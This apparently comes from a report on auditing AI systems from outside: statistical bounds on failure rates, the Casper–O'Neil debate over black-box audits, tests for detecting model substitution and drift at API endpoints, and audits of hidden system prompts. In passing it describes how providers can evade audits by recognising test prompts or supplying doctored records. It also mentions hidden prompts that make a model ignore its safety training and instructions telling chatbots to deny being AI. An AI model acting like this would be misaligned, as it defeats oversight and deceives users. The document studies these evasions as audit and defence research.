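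An evaluator who claims that a behaviour occurs at a certain rate has to specify which prompts, users and dates the rate covers, and then draw a representative sample of them. For example, the rate of harmful answers in the 2024 election study holds only for the questions and the portal that the study used.

The hardest claim to support is that a model never behaves in a certain way. As Casper and colleagues point out, a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. The evaluator has to assume that untested prompts and users resemble the tested ones, and should explain why that is reasonable. Usually the evidence supports only a weaker claim, such as that the behaviour occurs in fewer than 1% of requests like those tested.

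To find out why a behaviour occurs, an evaluator has to change one possible cause and hold the others fixed. They can do this with anything in the prompts they send. For example, they could send a hiring assistant several hundred copies of one job application, choosing a man's or a woman's name at random each time. If the applications with women's names score lower by more than chance would explain, the name caused the difference, even if the provider's configuration changed during the test. The experiment cannot show whether the bias came from the training data, post-training or the system prompt, because the evaluator cannot change any of those separately.

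### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose an evaluator asks a chatbot for dangerous chemical instructions 300 times and it never gives them. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

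So the bound is about 1%. For other numbers of trials, it is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) uses the same arithmetic to calculate that an evaluator needs 2,996 queries to have a 95% chance of encountering a condition that holds for one request in 1,000.

Even when a test finds no failures, the bound allows a failure rate just under 1%, which would produce almost 10,000 failures in a million such requests. The bound also covers only the kinds of prompt, account and date that the evaluator sampled. If all the prompts were in English and came from one paid account in one week, it does not cover requests in Vietnamese, from free accounts or in the following month.

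The trials must also be independent, which sticky routing can prevent by keeping each session on one server. Suppose 16% of sessions go to a faulty server. An evaluator who sends all 300 prompts in one session has an 84% chance of never reaching that server, and sending 3,000 prompts in the same session would not help. Later prompts mostly retest the same server, so the evaluator has far fewer than 300 independent trials.

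Now suppose that a fifth of users get a different system prompt, which the evaluator's account never receives. The failure rate across all users is

$$p_{\text{all}} = 0.8\,p_A + 0.2\,p_B$$

where *p*_A is the rate under the system prompt that the evaluator received and *p*_B the rate under the other one. The 300 trials put *p*_A below about 1%, but they contain no information about *p*_B, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. The overall rate could therefore be as high as 20.8%. If the second prompt leads to failure 30% of the time, the overall rate is at least 6%, six times the bound that the evaluator reported. Running 30,000 trials instead of 300 would lower the maximum only from 20.8% to 20.0%.

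Srivastava proves a general result about such cases. Let ε be the share of test queries in which a hidden condition holds, δ its share in real use, *L* the difference it makes to the average harm, and *m* the number of queries. For an evaluator who samples at random from a fixed set of test prompts, the expected error in estimating the overall harm is, in the worst case, at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

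In the example, ε is 0 and δ is 0.2. If the second prompt always causes failure and the first never does, *L* is 1, and the error is at least 5 percentage points for any number of queries. A simpler argument gives a larger minimum error. The overall failure rate may be 0% or 20%, and the evaluator sees the same answers in both cases, so any single estimate must be at least 10 points off in one of them.

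Srivastava also proves that choosing each query based on earlier answers does not remove the problem in the worst case. In the proof, the hidden condition is spread so evenly that every prompt is equally likely to meet it. Real conditions are often easier to guess. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car that its makers rarely tested in snow, and an evaluator who thought of snow could drive the car in it. Similarly, an evaluator who suspects that users get different system prompts can open more accounts. If the provider assigns the prompts to accounts at random, 14 accounts have about a 96% chance of including at least one from the other group. But if it assigns them by country, accounts opened in one office may all be in the same group.

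### Casper and colleagues against O'Neil

Researchers disagree about how much these limits matter. Casper and colleagues gave five reasons why black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who heads the algorithmic auditing firm ORCAA, replied to each in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe.

| Subject | Casper and colleagues | O'Neil |
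|---|---|---|
| General understanding | There are too many possible inputs to test, so evaluators choose them by rules of thumb and miss unusual failures | She uses all the historical data she can get, which shows how a system treated real people. Even its programmers don't really understand it |
| Components | Evaluators cannot study a filter separately from the rest of the system | True, but an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, not where |
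| Misleading results | A system can pass tests for discrimination although its reasoning is biased, and developers who know the tests can adjust its answers to them | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests |
| Explanations | Explanations that rely on outputs often get the cause of a decision wrong | True, but explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, so auditors should test for harm |
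| Repairs | Black-box results give developers little help in fixing a failure | True, but repairs are an engineer's job, and an auditor paid to make them would have a conflict of interest |

O'Neil calls all five points wrong, but she accepts the facts behind three of them and denies only that an auditor should care about them. Her objections to the other two are more about the facts.

For harm that is already happening to real users, good records of their conversations can be better evidence than either API queries or white-box access. Suppose a chatbot runs with one of two system prompts, and an auditor obtains the records of 300 randomly chosen users who each asked it one dangerous question. If about 60 of them had the second prompt, and it led to failure 30% of the time, the records would contain about 18 failures from that prompt. The auditor would find them without knowing that a second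 prompt existed. Someone who inspected the weights could miss the problem, because the system prompt is not in the weights.

But the records come from the companies, which provide them voluntarily or because a regulator insists. Casper and colleagues call this outside-the-box access, one of the two kinds they want auditors to have. O'Neil is therefore defending an audit without access to the model's internals, not one limited to queries. An academic with a paid API account has no such records and must invent prompts, as Casper and colleagues say. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* warns that incomplete data tends to understate disparities between groups, and that synthetic data tends to hide them. If the academic finds a disparity anyway, it deserves attention, but finding none is weak evidence of fairness.

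Good records may also be harder to obtain for chatbots than for the systems O'Neil usually has in mind. Chatbot logs contain private conversations, often with no record of what happened to the user afterwards, while a lender's file includes a decision about a named applicant. During the 2025 investigation, Anthropic's privacy rules limited even its own engineers' access to users' conversations, which made the bugs harder to find.

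Records of past use cannot show how a model responds to inputs nobody has tried. An unreleased model has no users, and millions of ordinary chats may include no serious attempt to build a weapon. An evaluator who wants to know whether an expert attacker could succeed has to search for the right input, and white-box access makes that search much more effective. Casper and colleagues note that some of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first found by searching inside an open model, whose weights anyone can inspect, and then transferred to the closed ones. Evaluators with white-box access can also train a model further to see whether harmful abilities return. For this kind of risk, O'Neil's historical data does not rebut the first premise.

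The two sides agree about the facts on components. A patient harmed by a health algorithm gains nothing from knowing which part failed. O'Neil's example is the US health company Optum and its treatment of Black patients. But a regulator sometimes has to judge a part on its own, for example when another company may sell the same model without the first company's filter.

O'Neil has a good answer to the first part of the dispute about misleading results, which is that a rejected applicant is harmed by the decision however the model reached it. But her answer depends on the system passing "consistently". To know that it will keep passing for other users and at later dates, an auditor must either have continuing access to representative records or assume that those cases resemble the tested ones.

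She does not address the second part, that developers may tailor the system to the test. *Fade to grey* (Le Merrer and Tredan, 2026) does, and compares it to the diesel scandal, in which cars lowered their emissions when they detected a test. The paper cites research by Fukuchi and colleagues in which a platform could give an auditor a doctored sample of its records that passed a fairness test, and the auditor could not distinguish it from an honest one. A company can also change its model after an audit while preserving every answer it gave during the audit, and large models have so many parameters that auditors cannot prevent this efficiently.

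Le Merrer and Tredan agree with Casper and colleagues that more information makes an audit more efficient, but add that auditors usually work with black-box access because they have no choice. Black-box methods also work on any system, whereas white-box methods must be tailored to each one. Every fact an auditor accepts from the provider gives the provider another opportunity to deceive. Le Merrer and Tredan recommend that auditors rely on as few such facts as possible and that the law provide a way to verify them. This applies to both O'Neil's records and documents about training.

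The paper O'Neil criticises partly supports her scepticism about explanations. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet work out in detail how the most advanced models compute their answers, so white-box access would not give an auditor a full explanation. But some laws, including in the European Union, may entitle a person to an explanation of an automated decision. An auditor checking compliance with such a law cannot dismiss explanations as nonsense, and access to a model's internals at least gives the auditor more ways to test them.

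The last point, about repairs, depends on what one thinks an audit is for. Casper and colleagues list six purposes: finding problems, encouraging responsible development, informing the public, helping developers fix faults, allowing scrutiny of a model without publishing it, and giving credit to careful companies. In her post, O'Neil treats only the first as an auditor's job. That fits her current work supplying statistical evidence for lawsuits against large technology companies, according to SuperDataScience's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On, with Dr. Cathy O'Neil* (2026). A court may need to know whether a system harmed a group of people, and how badly, without needing to know which component caused the harm.

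The paper's title also makes the two positions look further apart than they are. Its milder conclusion is that white-box and outside-the-box access allow substantially more scrutiny than black-box access alone, and that auditors should state what access they had. O'Neil relies heavily on company data, so she could accept most of that. Casper and colleagues warn that a poor audit can raise public trust without good reason. In a podcast episode, *Let's Do the Science! Talking Algorithms with Cathy O'Neill* (Frazier and O'Neil, 2026), O'Neil similarly discusses how audits can create a false sense of security.

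O'Neil still disagrees with Casper and colleagues about what should count as passing. She would accept consistently good results for real people, while they would also look inside the system for failures that nobody has seen yet. Her standard suits a hiring tool whose complete records a regulator can keep checking. If a model might help someone make a weapon, waiting for the first failure to appear in the records would be too late, so the stricter standard fits better. The evaluator who saw no failures in 300 trials from one account has neither the users' records nor access to the model's internals, and so cannot meet either standard.

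## Testing whether an endpoint serves the named model and stays the same

Before applying an audit result to a named model, an evaluator needs to know whether that model gave the answers. Substitution is when a provider names and bills for one model but answers with another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the likely replacements: a smaller model from the same family, a model from a different family, a version with extra training, or a quantised version. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 instead of 16, which saves memory and often speeds up answers but slightly changes the output probabilities. A provider may substitute to save money or because the named model's servers are overloaded. Drift is any change over time in how the endpoint behaves under the same model name, whatever the cause.

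To detect substitution, an evaluator needs a trusted copy of the named model to use as a reference. If the weights are public, the evaluator can download and run them. To check a reseller of a closed model, the evaluator can use the developer's own API as the reference. Wang and colleagues compared nine OpenAI models bought through OpenRouter with the same models at OpenAI's own endpoints, and their test found no differences. But they also cite a survey by Zhang and colleagues in which 45.8% of 24 reseller endpoints failed an identity check. One of these endpoints answered requests for GPT-5 with GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a test specifically for such resellers, also known as relays.

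When a closed model is served from its developer's own endpoint, the evaluator has no outside reference for its answers and can only compare them with earlier ones. This can reveal drift, but it cannot show that the first answers came from the named model.

### Why simple checks fail

Asking a model what it is is an unreliable way to identify it. Cai and colleagues asked four open-weight models and their quantised versions to identify themselves, 500 times each. The models gave at most their family and developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. When asked for their size or quantisation, they answered correctly less than 5% of the time. A one-line system prompt telling a model that it was Llama, made by Meta, also made its answers far less reliable.

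An evaluator could instead set both the endpoint and a local copy to always choose the most probable token, then compare the texts word for word. Cai and colleagues tried this with 100 prompts on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and the API outputs never exactly matched the local ones. Different hardware and serving software change the arithmetic slightly, and once one token differs, the rest of the answer can differ too.

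Benchmark scores have the opposite weakness, because they barely change when the model does. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU at full precision and 77.8% in an 8-bit version. Classifiers that recognise a model's writing style can tell different models apart about 98% of the time, according to earlier work that Cai and colleagues cite, but they did no better than guessing between a model and its quantised version. A useful test therefore has to tolerate random variation between answers and still detect small changes in how often each answer occurs.

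### Two tests that compare text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a comparison of two samples. The evaluator sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the reference model and the endpoint, and collects several answers to each prompt from both. The main experiments used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia text, with about 10 answers per prompt from each side.

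The next step is to measure how similar two answers to the same prompt are. The test counts the positions at which both have the same token or, for live APIs, the same character. It then compares the average similarity within each sample with the average similarity between the samples:

$$D = \bar{k}_{RR} + \bar{k}_{AA} - 2\,\bar{k}_{RA}$$

Here $\bar{k}_{RR}$ is the average similarity between two reference answers, $\bar{k}_{AA}$ between two API answers, and $\bar{k}_{RA}$ between a reference answer and an API answer. Suppose two answers from the same source agree at 12 positions on average. If the endpoint runs the reference model, mixed pairs should also agree at about 12, so *D* is about 0. If mixed pairs agree at only 10, *D* is 4. *D* estimates the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions.

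To test whether a *D* of 4 is larger than chance would produce, the evaluator pools the answers, randomly labels half of them "reference" and half "API", and recalculates *D*. The evaluator repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that give a *D* at least as large as the original. In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of five models.

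Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models at nine companies in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit precision, so an endpoint failed only if its answers differed from both. Eleven endpoints failed, including all of Perplexity's. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

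A failure means the answers had a different distribution, which doesn't prove that the weights were different. Perplexity's answers seemed less varied than the reference's, which a lower temperature would also cause. All of Together.ai's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded that company and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that needs only one API answer per prompt. The evaluator sends 100 ordinary user prompts to the endpoint and generates 100 answers to each with a local copy of the model. The evaluator then uses the local copy to score every answer, including those from the API. At each position in an answer, the local copy ranks all possible next tokens by probability, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the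 tokens that appear. An answer made entirely of top-ranked tokens scores 0, and less likely wording scores higher.

For each prompt, the evaluator works out where the API's answer falls among the 100 local ones. If it scores higher than 97 of them, its rank is 0.97. When the endpoint runs the same model, every rank is equally likely, so about 5 of the 100 prompts should give a rank above 0.95. If 30 do, the endpoint is writing text that the reference model finds unusual. The test puts the *n* ranks in ascending order, $r_{(1)}$ to $r_{(n)}$, and measures how far they are from an even spread:

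$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_{(k)} - \frac{k-0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

Zhu and colleagues compared the rank test with Gao and colleagues' test by varying the share of substituted answers from 0 to 100% and averaging each test's power over that range. Against a 4-bit version of Gemma 2 9B, the average was 0.39 for the rank test and 0.21 for Gao and colleagues' test. Neither test could distinguish the 8-bit version from the original, since both averages were below 0.05, the rate at which the tests are meant to flag an honest endpoint.

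### What weakens these tests

Cai and colleagues studied how such tests perform when a provider conceals a substitution. One problem is that substitutes closely resembling the original are hard to detect. In their experiment, Gao and colleagues' test had a power below 20% against an 8-bit version of the smaller Llama model, even when that version gave every answer. This is far below the median power of 77.4%, which covers several kinds of change, some of them much easier to detect.

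A substituted model is even harder to detect when it gives only some of the answers, because the evaluator's sample then consists mostly of genuine ones. With the larger Llama model, the test could detect an 8-bit version that gave all the answers. When the 8-bit version gave only 20% of them, the test flagged the endpoint about as often as it would flag one serving only the named model.

A provider might also recognise the test prompts and answer only those with the genuine model. Fixed benchmarks and repeated prompts are especially easy to recognise. Zhu and colleagues therefore use ordinary prompts and send each one once, but they did not try their test against a provider that knew how it worked. Finally, a provider can withhold information, such as log-probabilities. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test is reliable against a determined provider, and they see more promise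 in hardware attestation, in which a chip issues signed evidence of what it is running.

These weaknesses all lead to missed substitutions, but the tests can also flag endpoints for trivial reasons. When Zhu and colleagues checked a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, Gao and colleagues' test flagged it in every trial, while the rank test flagged it in 19%. The cause was a missing space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the rate for Gao and colleagues' test fell to 21%.

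### How an honest system prompt leads to a false accusation

A hidden system prompt can have a similar effect. Suppose the reference model begins an answer with "The capital is Paris", while the endpoint, instructed to be friendly, begins with "Sure! The capital is Paris". The weights and the information are the same, but the characters no longer line up. The rank test doesn't need them to line up, but it scores the endpoint's words with a reference model that runs without the instruction, so the friendly opening looks unusual.

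Wang and colleagues measured how a system message alone affects substitution tests, using five small open-weight models. They kept the weights, settings and template fixed and compared each model without a system message to the same model with one of three messages: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant." or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. Because the weights never changed, every rejection was a false positive. The tests included an adapted version of LLMmap, which compares the meaning of answers, and their own test, AgentProv.

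| Added system message | Gao and colleagues' test | Rank test | Adapted LLMmap | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Customer-service prompt | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Total | 10 of 15 (67%) | 8 of 15 (53%) | 3 of 15 (20%) | 1 of 15 (7%) |

The percentages come from only 15 comparisons. If those were independent, one failure in 15 would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 32%, and they are not fully independent because each model appears three times. The experiment is good evidence that added prompts often make the two older tests give wrong results, but much weaker evidence that AgentProv's false-alarm rate is as low as 7%.

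Whether these rejections are errors depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The older tests check whether two endpoints produce the same distribution of text, and adding a system prompt changes that distribution. Zhu and colleagues count this sensitivity as a strength, because their test reliably detected hidden prompts that told a model to ignore its safety training. Such a prompt could matter more to a user than a switch to 8-bit weights. But a difference in text doesn't by itself show that the provider has replaced the model.

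### Tool choices as a fingerprint

AgentProv, Wang and colleagues' alternative, tests which tool a model chooses rather than how it words its answers. Models from different developers acquire different habits when they are trained to use tools. If a user asks for a meeting and several equivalent calendar tools are available, one model may usually pick one company's tool while another model picks a different company's. A system prompt about tone is unlikely to change that choice. The test also works on services that return only the tool call, without the accompanying text.

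The evaluator uses 20 such situations and repeats each one 50 times at the endpoint and with the reference model. The order of the tools is random, and their descriptions have similar lengths and structures, so that neither position nor detail decides the choice. Failing to call a tool and writing a malformed call also count as outcomes. The model's fingerprint is the list of shares φ of all 1,000 answers that fall under each outcome in each situation. The test statistic is the squared distance between the reference's fingerprint and the suspect's:

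$$T = \sum_{k}\sum_{a}\left(\varphi^{R}_{k,a} - \varphi^{S}_{k,a}\right)^2$$

where *k* is the situation and *a* the outcome. If the reference chose Gmail 40 times and Outlook 10 times in one situation, and the suspect chose them 30 and 20 times, the shares are 0.040 and 0.010 against 0.030 and 0.020. That situation adds 0.0002 to *T*. The evaluator shuffles the labels within each situation 1,000 times and rejects the endpoint if the real *T* is larger than 95% of the shuffled values.

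AgentProv distinguished all 630 possible pairs of 36 open-weight models and never judged a model to be different from itself. Gao and colleagues' test did equally well, so AgentProv's advantage is its tolerance of added prompts rather than greater accuracy under clean conditions.

Of nine live OpenRouter endpoints for open-weight models, AgentProv accepted seven, the rank test accepted two, and Gao and colleagues' test accepted one. Five of the nine billed more input tokens than the evaluator's messages should have used, a sign of added prompts, and AgentProv accepted four of those five. This fits the theory that added prompts misled the text tests, but nobody outside the providers knows which weights were running, so AgentProv may instead have missed substitutions.

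AgentProv misses substitution when enough of the answers come from the named model. It detected GPT-4o mini replacing GPT-4o on 60% of requests, but not on 50%. When GPT-5.4 mini replaced GPT-5.4, it missed even a 60% substitution. A provider could save a lot of money through substitution without being detected.

### API-TAIL and the composite null

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from TokenRhythm Technologies, aims to detect partial substitution without accusing honest providers. Honest providers use different temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, and only some exclude improbable tokens, so there is no single output distribution that an honest endpoint must match.

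To allow for legitimate differences in configuration, a test can use a composite null hypothesis, which holds that the named model gave the answers under at least one of a set of legitimate configurations. The test should reject this hypothesis only if the answers are implausible under all of them. Gao and colleagues used a set with two precisions, while API-TAIL uses 16 to 19 configurations, depending on the model and the type of request. With a larger set, the test wrongly rejects fewer honest providers, but a dishonest one can pass more easily.

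The test depends on how the two kinds of change affect an endpoint's answers. A higher temperature makes all of them somewhat less likely under the named model, while partial substitution leaves most unchanged and adds a few very unlikely ones.

To measure surprise, the evaluator runs the named model on each returned answer and reads off the probability it gives to every token. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability, so improbable tokens have high surprisal. Let *s*ₜ be the surprisal of the token at position *t*, *H*ₜ the average surprisal if the model had chosen that token itself, and σₜ² the variance. At temperature *T*, the score of the whole answer is

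$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t \left(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

Suppose the tokens of an answer have a total surprisal of 54, while tokens chosen by the named model would average a total of 36 with a standard deviation of 5. The score is then (54 − 36)/5 = 3.6, so the answer is 3.6 standard deviations more surprising than the model's own text would be on average.

The evaluator doesn't know the endpoint's real temperature, so the software next performs temperature alignment. It tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which all the answers' scores add up to nearly zero. This removes any shift that the whole batch shares. Without alignment, the test's power fell to zero in three of the four main experiments, because its threshold had to allow for every legitimate temperature at once.

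Finally, the evaluator counts the answers that still score above 3. To decide how many are too many, they generate answers with the named model under each legitimate configuration *c*, simulate honest audits, and find the count *K* that only 5% of those audits exceed. The threshold is the largest of these values:

$$\tau = \max_{c}\; q_{0.95}(K \mid c)$$

For short answers from the Qwen model, the threshold was 7 out of 200. If the scores followed a normal distribution exactly, fewer than one genuine answer in 200 would score above 3, so most of the allowance is there because scores from real configurations don't fit that distribution exactly. The allowance also limits what the test can detect. At 10% substitution, about 20 of the 200 answers come from the substitute, and if no genuine answer scores above 3, at least 8 of those 20 must do so before the test flags the endpoint.

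The table below shows the power to detect 10% substitution with 200 requests. Short answers had at most 30 tokens. Long answers had up to 400 tokens and used the provider's default settings.

| Named model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
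| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The test almost always caught models from other families. It had the most trouble with Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the named model. When that release ran on its developer's platform and gave long answers, the test never detected it at 10% substitution. Doubling the number of requests to 400 did not help, and at 25% substitution the power was still only 0.07. The test caught the same release from another provider 69% of the time, so its power depends on both the substitute model and how it is served. A clean result therefore does not rule out that an older release answered a quarter of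 the requests.

Mei and colleagues also ran the two older tests with the same set of legitimate configurations, and both had zero power against the main substitutes at 10% substitution. They had to adapt those tests, and gave Gao and colleagues' test only two answers per prompt instead of about 10. A separate run on Qwen with 10 answers per prompt also detected no substitution, even at 25%. This makes it less likely that an unfair comparison explains the older tests' poor results, though the company ran both the new test and the older ones.

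On 26 endpoints that Mei and colleagues classed as plain and honest, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%, and most were close to zero. But they judged honesty from documentation, provider metadata and a short check of whether the temperature setting worked, so the 26 could have included an endpoint that secretly substituted another model. They also excluded endpoints that used 4-bit weights, ignored the temperature setting or disclosed their own system prompts.

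One provider that openly adds a system prompt to Qwen3.8-27B failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. With long answers from Gemma, an endpoint whose only known peculiarity was ignoring the temperature setting failed 13% of audits. API-TAIL therefore does not solve the problem that AgentProv addresses. Its composite null covers only the configurations that the evaluator thought to include, and a provider's unusual system prompt may not be among them.

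An evaluator who tests many endpoints should also expect some flags to be wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 endpoints substitute models, and a test catches all of them with a 5% false-alarm rate. It will also flag about 48 of the 950 other endpoints, so nearly half of the flags will be false. Repeating the test with new prompts removes false flags caused by chance, but not those caused by a hidden system prompt, because the system prompt will still be there.

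An API-TAIL audit costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. But it needs the named model's weights, because the evaluator has to compute the probability of every possible token. When the calculation used only the 20 most probable tokens, the number that some APIs return, the test's power on long Qwen answers fell from 0.69 to 0.08. The test therefore cannot check a reseller of GPT or Claude models. An evaluator would instead have to use a test that compares samples, such as AgentProv, and take the reference samples from the developer's endpoint.

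### Detecting drift without a reference model

Drift became a public dispute in 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which included the prime-number test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described earlier. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a large fall in scores can reflect changed behaviour rather than lost capability.

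A model's test score can fall without any loss of ability. Suppose a test asks whether each of 100 numbers is prime, and all of them are. A model that always answers yes scores 100%, and one that always answers no scores 0%, although neither can recognise a prime. An update that changed only the model's usual answer from yes to no would therefore lower its score from 100% to 0%. Adding 100 numbers that aren't prime would expose this, because both versions would then score 50%.

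A change in answer format can cause problems for a business whose software relies on that format, even if the model is as capable as before. A regulator who wants to know whether a model can still help with a dangerous task needs evidence about capability, which requires varied prompts and a balanced test. The newer methods for detecting drift test only whether something changed, which makes them much cheaper than rerunning a benchmark.

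Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send an endpoint the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. The numbers vary a little between identical requests, so the evaluator collects several replies at each of two dates and averages the log-probability of each token. If ā₁ᵢ and ā₂ᵢ are the averages for token *i* on the two dates, and *n* is the number of tokens, the test statistic is

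$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_{1i} - \bar{a}_{2i}\right|$$

Shuffling the replies between the dates shows how large *S* would be by chance. A one-letter prompt is enough because most modifications affect all of a model's weights, which changes its response to almost any prompt. The researchers tested the method on 290 slightly altered versions of five small models and found that it could detect changes as small as one step of extra training. At GPT-4.1's prices, one request an hour for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test and $332 for a set of 100 algebra questions.

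They then monitored 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months. Fireworks' 14 endpoints showed nine likely changes, a rate of 2.2 per endpoint per year, and the 71 at Chutes showed 11, a rate of 0.8. If changes came at random at Fireworks' rate, about 11% of its endpoints would go a year without one. Many of these changes may be harmless, since new hardware or software can cause them too.

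The method's main limitation is that only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints the researchers could reach return log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect small changes from text alone. It uses border inputs, prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most probable next token.

At a very low temperature, such a tie is extremely sensitive to small changes in the model. When the two raw scores are equal, each token has a 50% chance. If a change to the model raises one score by 0.03, that token's chance rises to 95% at temperature 0.01, but only to 50.7% at temperature 1. If one token was already well ahead, the same change would make no visible difference at the low temperature, because the model would output that token before and after.

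The evaluator finds border inputs by sending random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial APIs tested. The evaluator records how often each answer occurs and repeats the prompts later. If a prompt that used to produce two answers now produces only one, the endpoint has probably changed. Chauvin and colleagues report that the method is about as accurate as log-probability tracking and costs about a thirtieth as much as other text-only methods. They also applied it to 131 live endpoints.

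However, it needs control over temperature, which Anthropic's recent models don't allow. They also don't return log-probabilities, according to the list Cai and colleagues compiled in March 2025. For such models, an evaluator may have to collect larger samples of ordinary answers and compare them with earlier ones using Gao and colleagues' test.

Frequent testing requires a low false-alarm rate. A test that runs every hour with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 438 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed. To expect no more than one a year, the evaluator would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% per test.

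An evaluator can't tell from a genuine alarm whether the weights, the system prompt or the hardware changed, or whether the model got better or worse. Finding out what the change means for users requires rerunning the original behavioural tests, and the alarm is mainly useful for showing when to do that. Kirgis and colleagues had results for ChatGPT-5 from August and October 2025, so they could date its reversal only to within two months. An hourly record might have narrowed that to a day.

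## Hidden system prompts: their content, effects and detection

An added system prompt can make a text comparison falsely suggest that a provider has swapped models. It can also change the answers a user gets from the same weights, so an evaluator needs to know what such prompts usually contain and how much of a particular prompt an outsider can learn.

### Who writes the instructions

Several companies may write parts of the system prompt for a single product. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain in which the model's developer writes general instructions, the company that deploys the model adds its own, and the user's message comes last. In the paper's example, the developer tells the model to be a helpful assistant, and a recipe service tells it to suggest healthy food. A user who asks what to cook then gets a healthy recipe without asking for one.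 When instructions conflict, OpenAI's published rules rank its own messages above the application developer's, and the application developer's above the user's.

Each of these parties usually sees only what it wrote, so if the recipe service starts treating some customers worse than others, its owner can't tell whose instructions are the cause. Users can also add instructions, as in ChatGPT's settings, which let people describe their interests and values. Even reading the combined text would not show exactly how the model would behave. Neumann and colleagues cite research in which models had trouble following complex instructions, particularly in long conversations.

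### What collected prompts contain

In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited the system prompts of 88 commercial products, including chatbots, coding assistants and search tools. They looked for instructions that protect users or work against them in eight areas, including privacy, truthfulness and openness about being an AI, and ignored instructions that only make the product function. They counted "NEVER lie or make things up" as protective and "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant" as problematic.

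Claude Opus 4.6 first proposed passages and labels. Six trained annotators then checked them, and three experts made the final decisions. A passage counted as problematic only if all three experts agreed. Of the 88 products, 87 had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 had them in all eight areas. Thirty-four products (39%) had at least one problematic instruction.

The abstract also gives a total of 3,249 classified instructions. The paper describes a smaller final dataset of 1,818 passages, which have 2,420 labels because a passage can belong to more than one area. Only 74 of those labels were problematic, about two for each of the 34 products.

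The instructions counted in the 39% vary widely in seriousness. The most common problems, found in 18% of products, concerned users' control over what the product does. For example, coding assistants and other agents often had instructions to carry out planned actions without asking first. Some users would want this, but far fewer people would want a chatbot to hide that it is an AI. The experts also set aside 29 borderline passages, including an instruction for a chatbot never to suggest ending the conversation.

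Lin and colleagues report that prompts became more protective between 2024 and the end of 2025, as the average number of protective instructions per product rose from 15.0 to 38.4. But average prompt length rose even faster, from about 9,000 characters to over 30,000. By these averages, protective instructions per 1,000 characters fell from about 1.7 to less than 1.3. Counting instructions is also a poor way to measure how a product behaves. About 40% of products had no protective instruction on handling unsafe requests, but their models may refuse such requests anyway because of post-training.

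In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) studied what system prompts are mostly about. They gathered 407 files attributed to 62 companies and used a simple program to sort the paragraphs by keyword.

| Subject of the paragraph | Share of words |
|---|---|
| Tools and how to call them | 58.0% |
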